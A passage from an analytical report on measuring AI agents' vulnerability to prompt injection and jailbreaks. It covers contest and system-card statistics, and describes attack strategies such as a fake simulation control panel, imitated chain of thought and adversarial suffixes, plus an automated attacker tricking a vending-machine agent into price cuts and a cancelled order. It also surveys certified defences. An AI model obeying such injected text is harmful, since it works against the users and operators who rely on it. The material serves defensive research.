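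Suppose that 99 of every 100 attempts come from novices, who succeed 0.1% of the time, and one comes from an expert, who succeeds 40% of the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, the same as the rate for Opus 4.5. If novices make ten times as many attempts, the average falls to 0.14%, although the model is no safer and the expert still succeeds 40% of the time.

Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results of the real contest. One person wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and offering it a fake control panel. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

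After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. Some of this increase comes from retesting models on attacks that had already worked on them, but an attacker would reuse those attacks too. At least half of the rerun attacks that had originally worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model. An attacker with one of the 44 selected attacks on Opus 4.5 therefore has roughly a 50% chance of success in the right scenario, about a hundred times the 0.5% average.

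The reruns also show that a fixed test can badly underestimate a model's vulnerability when its attacks were chosen for beating a weaker model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out the same asymmetry.

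For safety reasons, the organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and failed against every commercial model they tried. A company that ran these attacks on one of those commercial models would probably see no successes and could compute a 95% upper bound of 3.1% on the success rate. The bound would be meaningless because the organisers chose the attacks for failing on such models.

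Dziemian and colleagues give confidence intervals for each of the three kinds of agent, but not for each model. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools (4.68% to 4.96%), 3.13% on agents that operate a screen (2.96% to 3.31%) and 2.51% on coding agents (2.41% to 2.62%). Intervals this narrow come from treating every attempt as independent, but participants averaged 585 attempts each. If attempts by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 30, and an interval for the whole contest should be more than five times as wide as the usual formula gives, and would still apply only to people like these contestants.

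The contest is more useful for comparing models. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised which one each participant saw first, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The organisers found no clear link between the number of people attacking a model and its success rate. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence about which models resisted these contestants better. However, the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models and asked companies to switch off external filters, so the products people use may behave differently.

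### GPT-Red on the same scenarios

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained only to attack other models, which OpenAI used in July 2026 to test how much a better attacker could do. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

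OpenAI then ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the arena, whose scenarios were not used in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

That comparison may overstate GPT-Red's advantage over people. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts either side had or give an interval for either percentage. If the human figure comes from the original contest, people also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most other models, because it was included only in the second of the two main waves. Even so, the human result was not an upper bound, since GPT-Red reached 84% against the same defender. Most of the scenarios that had looked safe were vulnerable.

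The success rate of an attack strategy varies just as much with who uses it. In the arena, fake chain of thought had the highest average success rate of the 27 strategies the organisers identified, at 4.3% over 13,878 attempts. In this strategy, the injected text imitates the agent's reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red used attacks that OpenAI calls by the same name, with success rates reaching 95% or more on GPT-5.1. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's attacks were direct injections and the arena's were indirect, but a tester who dismissed the strategy because of the 4.3% rate would have made a serious mistake.

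GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls, then used what it had learned on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

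### How success grows with attempts

Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.5 put the attack success rate at 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

The shortfall arises because some combinations of scenario and attack are much harder than others, as in the first section's examples. The rest of the curve depends on how hard the hardest combinations are, and the early attempts provide little information about that. The table compares the measured rates with the rates implied by four simple assumptions about the scenarios.

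| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – |
| All equally vulnerable | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Vulnerability varies smoothly (a beta distribution) | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85% | 99% |
| 61% give way on 7.7% of attempts, 39% never | 4.7% | 33.6% | 61% | 61% |
| The same, but the 39% give way once in 2,000 attempts | 4.7% | 33.8% | 63% | 76% |

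The second, third and fourth assumptions all match the first two measurements almost exactly, but their predictions for a hundred attempts range from 61% to 85%. The measurement at a hundred attempts rules out the smooth spread but doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, even though one implies that 39% of scenarios are permanently safe and the other that an attacker with 10,000 attempts breaks nearly all scenarios. A developer who wants to know the success rate after 1,000 attempts has to either run about that many or rely on an assumption about the tail, as the extreme value forecasts described earlier do.

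All four assumptions also give each scenario a fixed chance of success per attempt. An attacker who learns from failures can raise that chance, so her cumulative chance of success could rise faster than even the row with equal vulnerability shows.

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) saw a similar flattening in its January 2025 agent-hijacking test, where success rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. Both numbers would follow if attacks never succeeded in a fifth of the cases and each attempt succeeded 71% of the time in the rest.

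In one test in the Opus 5 system card, all of an automated attacker's successes came from a single scenario. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is 0.54% overall but about 7.5% in the scenario where they occurred. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

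With so few scenarios, the success rates for many attempts are very uncertain. VentureBeat reports that in a similar screen-based test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its later tests. If this test also had 14, the 95% intervals would run from 49% to 95% without safeguards and from 29% to 82% with them. Running more attempts in the same 14 scenarios would hardly narrow these intervals. In a coding test, no attack succeeded against the same model, even after 200 attempts.

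### The developers' own figures

The table below lists recent results from Anthropic's July system card, its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

"Contest attacks" are texts that Gray Swan selected from its contests because they worked on several models. Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. The browser attacks come from professional red-teamers.

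With the "fallback" safeguard, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that a classifier flags as possible hacking or dangerous biology. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a second classifier that can block the agent's actions.

| Model | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios | Safeguards | Attack success |
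|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | Contest attacks | 15 | 28 | None added | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Contest attacks | 15 | 28 | Any in the public service | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | Contest attacks, larger set | 15 | 37 | Fallback | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Contest attacks, larger set | 15 | 37 | Fallback | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | Shade, coding | 200 | 40 | Fallback | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios |
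| Claude Opus 5, September | Stronger Shade, coding | 200 | 40 | Fallback | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger Shade, coding | 200 | 40 | Fallback | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger Shade, coding | 200 | 40 | Fallback and probes | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, computer use | 200 | 14 | Fallback | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
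| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser attacks | 10 | 110 | Fallback and auto mode | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.05% of attempts |

None of these figures comes with a confidence interval. For some of them a reader can work one out.

**Fable 5.1 and the contest attacks.** The 1.0% success rate within 15 attempts is based on five successes. Anthropic reports one in the 1,653 runs that the fallback model answered and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or 0.07% overall. The published rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15 are almost exactly what repeated draws from those 7,124 runs would give. The figure for 15 attempts therefore probably comes from resampling single runs, not from attackers who learned between attempts. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is 0.02% to 0.16% for one attempt and roughly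 0.3% to 2.5% for 15. Fable 5.1 still looks better than Opus 5 on this test.

Gray Swan's contestants wrote those attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that took part in the contests because the attacks are often tailored to them and work better on them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means every reported rate is for a model the attackers had never seen.

Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks to the test. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones must have averaged about 13.5%. The September test also included fallback, so the new scenarios may not explain the whole increase. An interval around the July figure would not have accounted for scenarios that Gray Swan had not yet written.

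In July, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of coding attempts. In September the rate was 2.68%, probably because Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack, was now answering more than half the requests. Gray Swan then trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, and at least once in every scenario.

The ranking of the models also changed. The older Shade succeeded much less often against Opus 5 (2.68%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.26%), but Opus 5 was the easiest of the four tested models for the newer Shade to attack. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate both times, though its rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

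Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it, and because real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 attempts unnoticed. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but they don't make 2.68% a valid upper bound, since the older Shade had the same advantages. Gray Swan had also trained the older Shade on earlier Claude models and run it unchanged on the new ones, so this "adaptive" attacker had adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5.

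None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the stronger test led to a successful attack. All the successes came through Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of requests. The zero-success formula would give Fable 5.1 an upper bound of 0.11%, but the 2,826 requests are not a random sample of the attacks. A classifier chose them based on their content, and the injections most likely to work may also be the most likely to look like hacking. Users of the product face the combined system, for which the attack success rate was 56.87%, or 12.80% with probes.

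In the browser tests, zero successes in 110 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios in which these attacks would succeed. The red-teamers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that didn't have auto mode's protection in this test, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who practises against auto mode itself. Without auto mode or probes, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of the 110 scenarios.

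Two earlier results show that a model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. A month later, the browser attacks succeeded against the same model in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model in the table whose developer says it trained the model against the attacker used in the test, GPT-Red. OpenAI measured the 0.05% attack success rate on scenarios held out from training, so the model had not simply memorised them. But it had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might use methods that GPT-Red never found. OpenAI reports that training its attackers further keeps turning up new threats that break existing models.

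Gray Swan's contest attacks provide an outside check. A single attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, about 60 times the 0.05% rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. The contest attacks are indirect, so part of the gap may reflect the type of injection. OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% on several of its own indirect injection benchmarks, so the failure rate there could be as high as 3%. The 0.05% rate is therefore not a reliable guide to the risk from hidden instructions in emails.

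Anthropic says the browser scenarios never appeared in the Claude models' training. But the arena's organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models to help it improve their defences, so later Claude models may have trained on texts related to those in Gray Swan's benchmark.

Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in its earlier tests had let the model reason step by step. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's attack success rate without thinking was reported in July as 0.39% (11 successes in 2,800 attempts) and corrected in September to 3.57%. The September test also introduced fallback, but the rate *with* thinking fell between the two tests, so the mislabelling is the more likely cause of the increase. A 95% interval for the original figure would have had an upper limit of about 0.7%, well below the corrected rate, because it accounts for sampling error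 but not for testing the wrong configuration.

### Injections found in real use

Contests and developers' tests recruit attackers, while the web surveys by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google, described earlier, looked at what people had posted online. The surveys found mostly crude injections, but their searches would tend to miss disguised ones, so even a few disguised injections in the results could mean that many more went undetected.

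Suppose a search catches 90% of crude injections but only 2% of well-disguised ones, and it finds 99 crude injections and one disguised one. There would then be about 110 crude injections and 50 disguised ones in total, so disguised injections would make up about 31% of all injections but only 1% of those found. Nobody knows the real catch rates, so the surveys can't be used to work out how common disguised injections are. Researchers could estimate the catch rate for disguised injections by planting some of their own and checking how many the search finds.

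Surveys also count texts, but the harm depends on how many agents read and obey each one. One good text on a popular page could mislead thousands of agents, yet a survey would give it far less weight than a thousand copies of a failed template that may do nothing. A single snapshot also can't show whether an attacker would improve a text after it failed, which is the skill that matters most against a new defence.

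A decoy could measure more directly how real attackers respond to failure. A company might run an assistant with a fake salary file, let outsiders email it, and record what each sender does after a failed attempt. If most senders gave up or repeated the same attack, the average success rate across current attackers would be a fair guide to next month's losses. If a few kept revising their attacks until they got the file, the company could begin to plot real attackers' success rate against the number of attempts, though only for those who believed the decoy was real.

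## Guarantees that hold for a stated class of attackers

A bound averaged over test attacks fails because the attacker chooses her text after the tester has drawn the sample. Some guarantees avoid this by relying on random choices made by the defender, which the attacker can't set, instead of on a random sample of attacks. A proof then covers every attack in a stated class, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Other guarantees cover every attack in a stated class without using randomness.

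### Randomised smoothing

Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for noise that follows a bell curve. Their procedure for certifying one image has four steps:

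1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and classify each copy. The most common label is the provisional answer.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the chance that a noisy copy gets the label, using a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.
4. If p is above one half, certify the label for every image within a distance R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

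Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered one. These form two bell curves with slightly different centres, so the defender knows both distributions and can carry a bound from one to the other, as cryptographers do. In the worst case, an alteration of size d reduces the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. In the example, an alteration of size 0.5 leaves the winner at least 61% of the vote, and any alteration smaller than 0.64 leaves it a majority. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and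 that chance comes entirely from the defender's noise.

On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly. For 49% of images, the label was correct and no alteration smaller than 0.5 could change it. With more noise, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.0, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain with an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius.

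### Hiding and changing text at random

Words can't change by a tiny amount, so some methods for text hide tokens instead. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show a model a random k of a request's N tokens and have it label the request as safe or harmful. They repeat this with new random selections and take a vote. If an attacker has changed R of the tokens, a selection misses all of them with probability

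P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Selections that miss the changed tokens give the same label as before, so the attacker can take at most 1 − P₀ from the winning share. The label is safe if

p − (1 − P₀) > 1/2.

If the model receives 10 of 100 tokens at a time and p is 95%, the certificate holds with five changed tokens, where P₀ is 58%, but fails with six, where P₀ is 52%.

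The condition printed in the paper is looser. With two labels it reduces to p > 1 − P₀, which in this example would certify 24 changed tokens. More than 94% of the selections would then contain at least one of the attacker's tokens, which is more than enough to change the result of the vote, so the printed condition doesn't give a valid certificate. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based jailbreaks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The error in the certificate doesn't affect this measurement, which covers one kind of attack.

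SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always stops working once k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models and found that the attack success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changes but did not reach zero. They instead assume that the success rate is at most ε after k changes, and estimate ε from known attacks. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, changing six characters brought the success rate below 5%. PAIR, which writes jailbreaks in ordinary language, would need more changes.

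The guarantee depends on which attacks were measured. An attacker who searches for suffixes that survive random changes can exceed the measured ε. Averaging over suffixes can also hide a dangerous one. If one suffix in 20 survives every change and the others survive none, the average survival rate is 5%, but the vote never stops that one suffix.

### Erasing the attacker's suffix

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. In the simplest case, an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The paper's method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request,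 so if the filter flags that request on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

The union bound described earlier would require testing about 10⁹⁴ suffixes. Erase-and-check covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter. Its certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without a suffix, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier tested on 120 requests. The classifier missed none of the 120, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.5% on the share of similar requests that any such suffix could get past it.

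The Llama 2 version wrongly blocked about 3% of safe requests with up to 20 tokens erased. The number of checks grows quickly as the class of attacks gets broader. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the method must check every combination of tokens to erase. With the small classifier, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six.

Kumar and colleagues studied jailbreaks, and their guarantee only partly carries over to prompt injection. Erasing a jailbreaker's suffix leaves a request that the filter already detects. The sender of the newsletter also writes the instruction itself, so she can word it in a way that the filter misses even after any suffix is erased.

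### A vote over ten passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) assumes a limit on the number of passages the attacker controls instead of the number of words. Its defence, RobustRAG, protects systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. The model reads each passage in a separate call, and software then combines the answers. A malicious passage can be any length and contain any text, but it affects only one of the answers being combined.

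Suppose the office assistant retrieves ten passages to find out when a contract ends, and an attacker has planted one of them. Of the other nine, six support June and three support March, so June wins the vote even if the planted passage supports March. If the nine had split five to four, the attacker could have forced a tie, and there would be no guarantee. The guarantee requires the winner's lead among the honest passages to be larger than the number of planted ones. If the attacker could instead rewrite one of ten honest passages, she could move a vote from June to March, so June would need a lead of more than two among the original ten.

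Llama 2 7B answered 79% of multiple-choice questions correctly without RobustRAG and 78% with it. For 69% of the questions, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer whatever a single planted passage contained. Votes are harder to count when answers are open-ended, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords and has the model write an answer from the common ones. With Mistral 7B, this method answered 71% of short-answer questions correctly when there was no attack, but guaranteed a correct answer under attack for only 38%. The test had 100 questions, so the 95% interval for the 38% figure runs from about 28% to 48%. An attacker who can choose which questions to target would pick ones where few genuine passages agree.

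*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of documents the search engine ranked higher. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, an injection in the top-ranked of ten documents cut accuracy from 77% to 49% without the defence and from 76% to 70% with it.

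The theorem allows an attacker to control up to a fifth of the documents, if there are enough documents and the second model makes few mistakes. When one document in ten is malicious, the second model must wrongly report contradictions between honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The chosen model mislabels about 9% of pairs on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure slightly different errors, but the results suggest the assumption may fail, especially when an attacker writes one of the answers.

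Two other defences apply similar ideas. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines numerical representations of the retrieved passages and certifies a bound on the attacker's influence. In one setting it had 62% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate, though the 1% was measured against a known poisoning attack rather than certified. *SMSR* (2026) adapts random hiding to an agent's long-term memory, assuming the attacker controls a limited number of entries.

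### Paying an invoice from several sources

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) certifies an agent's action instead of an answer. When an agent has an invoice to pay, a model reads the payee, amount and account from each document separately, and ordinary software decides whether to pay. If at most k of N independent sources are corrupt, the true value gets at least N − k votes and a false one gets at most k. The software can identify the true value whenever N is greater than 2k, so it needs three sources if one is corrupt and five if two are. With only two sources, it can still refuse to pay when they disagree.

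The experiment tested five models with five sources, one of them corrupt. The injection fooled every model except Claude Opus 4.8. Agents using the other four models made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks when they relied on their own reading of all the documents. The certified version made no wrong payments in 54 attacks per model, and refused at most 4% of payments when there was no attack.

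But independent sources are scarce. Of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, only about 15% appeared on lists from three or more separate authorities. None of 450 software packages had three independent records of where their code came from; 16% appeared to, but two of those records depended on GitHub. Bank account numbers often come from a single document, in which case the software has to rely on a list of approved accounts. The proof also assumes that the model reads honest documents correctly. One model reads them all, so a systematic error could corrupt every vote.

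### Conformal thresholds with a safety margin

A conformal threshold loses its guarantee when an attacker edits her text after seeing the threshold. Robust versions restore the guarantee for edits of limited size. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) averages the score over random noise, calculates how far an allowed edit could move that average, and shifts the threshold by that amount.

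Random hiding shows how this could work for an injection detector. Suppose suspicion scores run from 0 to 1, and the developer averages each email's score over random selections of 10 of its 100 tokens. Each token appears in a tenth of the selections, so changing it moves the average by at most 0.1. If the developer uses 999 calibration attacks to set the threshold at 0.7, lowering it to 0.6 preserves the 99.9% guarantee against an attacker who changes any one token. For five tokens, the developer would have to lower it to 0.28, which could block a lot of ordinary mail. The developer also has to leave room for sampling error in the averages.

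The rank argument still works because the software treats calibration attacks and new emails the same way. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that symmetric noise of this kind preserves exchangeability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also covers edits to the calibration data.

These guarantees assume that the attacker starts with a text exchangeable with the calibration attacks and changes it slightly. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes the allowed changes as a ball around the clean input. An injection written from scratch has no such starting point. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require one, but it limits only the running total of misses.

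### Free paragraphs and long tasks

An injection is usually a whole paragraph, and the attacker can write whatever she likes in it. Suppose she wrote 100 of the newsletter's 1,000 tokens. A random selection of seven tokens has a better than even chance of including at least one of hers, so a certified vote could show the model at most six tokens at a time, too few to summarise the newsletter. Erase-and-check would have to test about 95,000 versions of the newsletter, each with a different block of up to 100 tokens removed, and a false alarm on any version would block the newsletter.

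Voting over documents can handle a long injection, but only if several documents answer the same question. When a user asks for a summary of the inbox, each email is usually the only source for what it says. Pandey and colleagues chose not to use AgentDojo because it provides one source per fact, so their software would always refuse to act.

Long tasks are harder still to certify. Even without an attacker, one run of an agent might search the files first while another opens the calendar, which would split the vote. Each step also depends on earlier ones, so certifying the whole task requires certifying every step. If each step of a 20-step task had an independent 95% chance of being certifiable, the whole task would have a 36% chance. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining facts from several passages.

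*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. The proof assumes that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that harmfulness varies smoothly from prompt to prompt. On any path from a safe prompt to a harmful one, some prompt lies exactly at the safety threshold. The defence doesn't change the safe prompts next to it, so it can't change that one either. This result covers only borderline prompts, but under stronger assumptions a whole region stays unsafe. The theorem doesn't rule out better training, new architectures or defences that give up some usefulness, as many of the certified defences above do by abstaining or blocking harmless inputs.

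### Rates for a stated attack budget

Without a certificate, a developer can still report how often a named attacker succeeded with a stated number of attempts and level of access. For example, the rates from Dziemian and colleagues apply to contestants who could see the whole conversation. A buyer can compare those conditions with the ones she expects attackers to have.

An attacker's measured success rate is evidence of at least that much risk. Suppose an attacker with 200 attempts breaks 20 of 40 scenarios. The 95% interval for its success rate is 34% to 66%. The 34% is also a lower limit for the best attacker with that budget, but the 66% is an upper limit only for the attacker tested, because another attacker might do better with the same budget. Gray Swan's two versions of Shade, for example, had the same budget but very different success rates. A rate of zero, like the one Deep and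 colleagues reported for output filtering, gives a lower limit of zero, which is not evidence of risk but does not prove safety.

If attackers have few enough options, a tester can try them all. Suppose attackers can only copy 54 published templates and send each one once. If a tester runs all 54 on each of 1,000 independent tasks and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks these attackers could break is 0.3%. This bound doesn't cover attackers who rewrite a template.

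A certificate and a tested attack can also bound worst-case accuracy from below and above. In RobustRAG's short-answer test, Mistral 7B had a certified accuracy of 38% against any single malicious passage and was 72% accurate under the injections that Xiang and colleagues tried. The worst possible single-passage attack would therefore leave accuracy on those questions somewhere between 38% and 72%. Narrowing that range would take a better certificate or a stronger attack.

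### Permission rules outside the model

Like Progent, CaMeL uses fixed rules to limit the harm an injection can do, not how often one fools the model. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model plans the task from the user's request, and another, with no access to tools, reads untrusted text. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. The newsletter could still fool the second model, but the policy can stop the salary file from going to an outside address. The rules don't check whether permitted data is true, so the newsletter could still put a false claim in the user's summary.

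*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, in the proof checker Lean, limits on how untrusted data can influence an agent, even if the attacker chooses all of that data. An agent built on this system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness. CaMeL also writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features of that language prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow.
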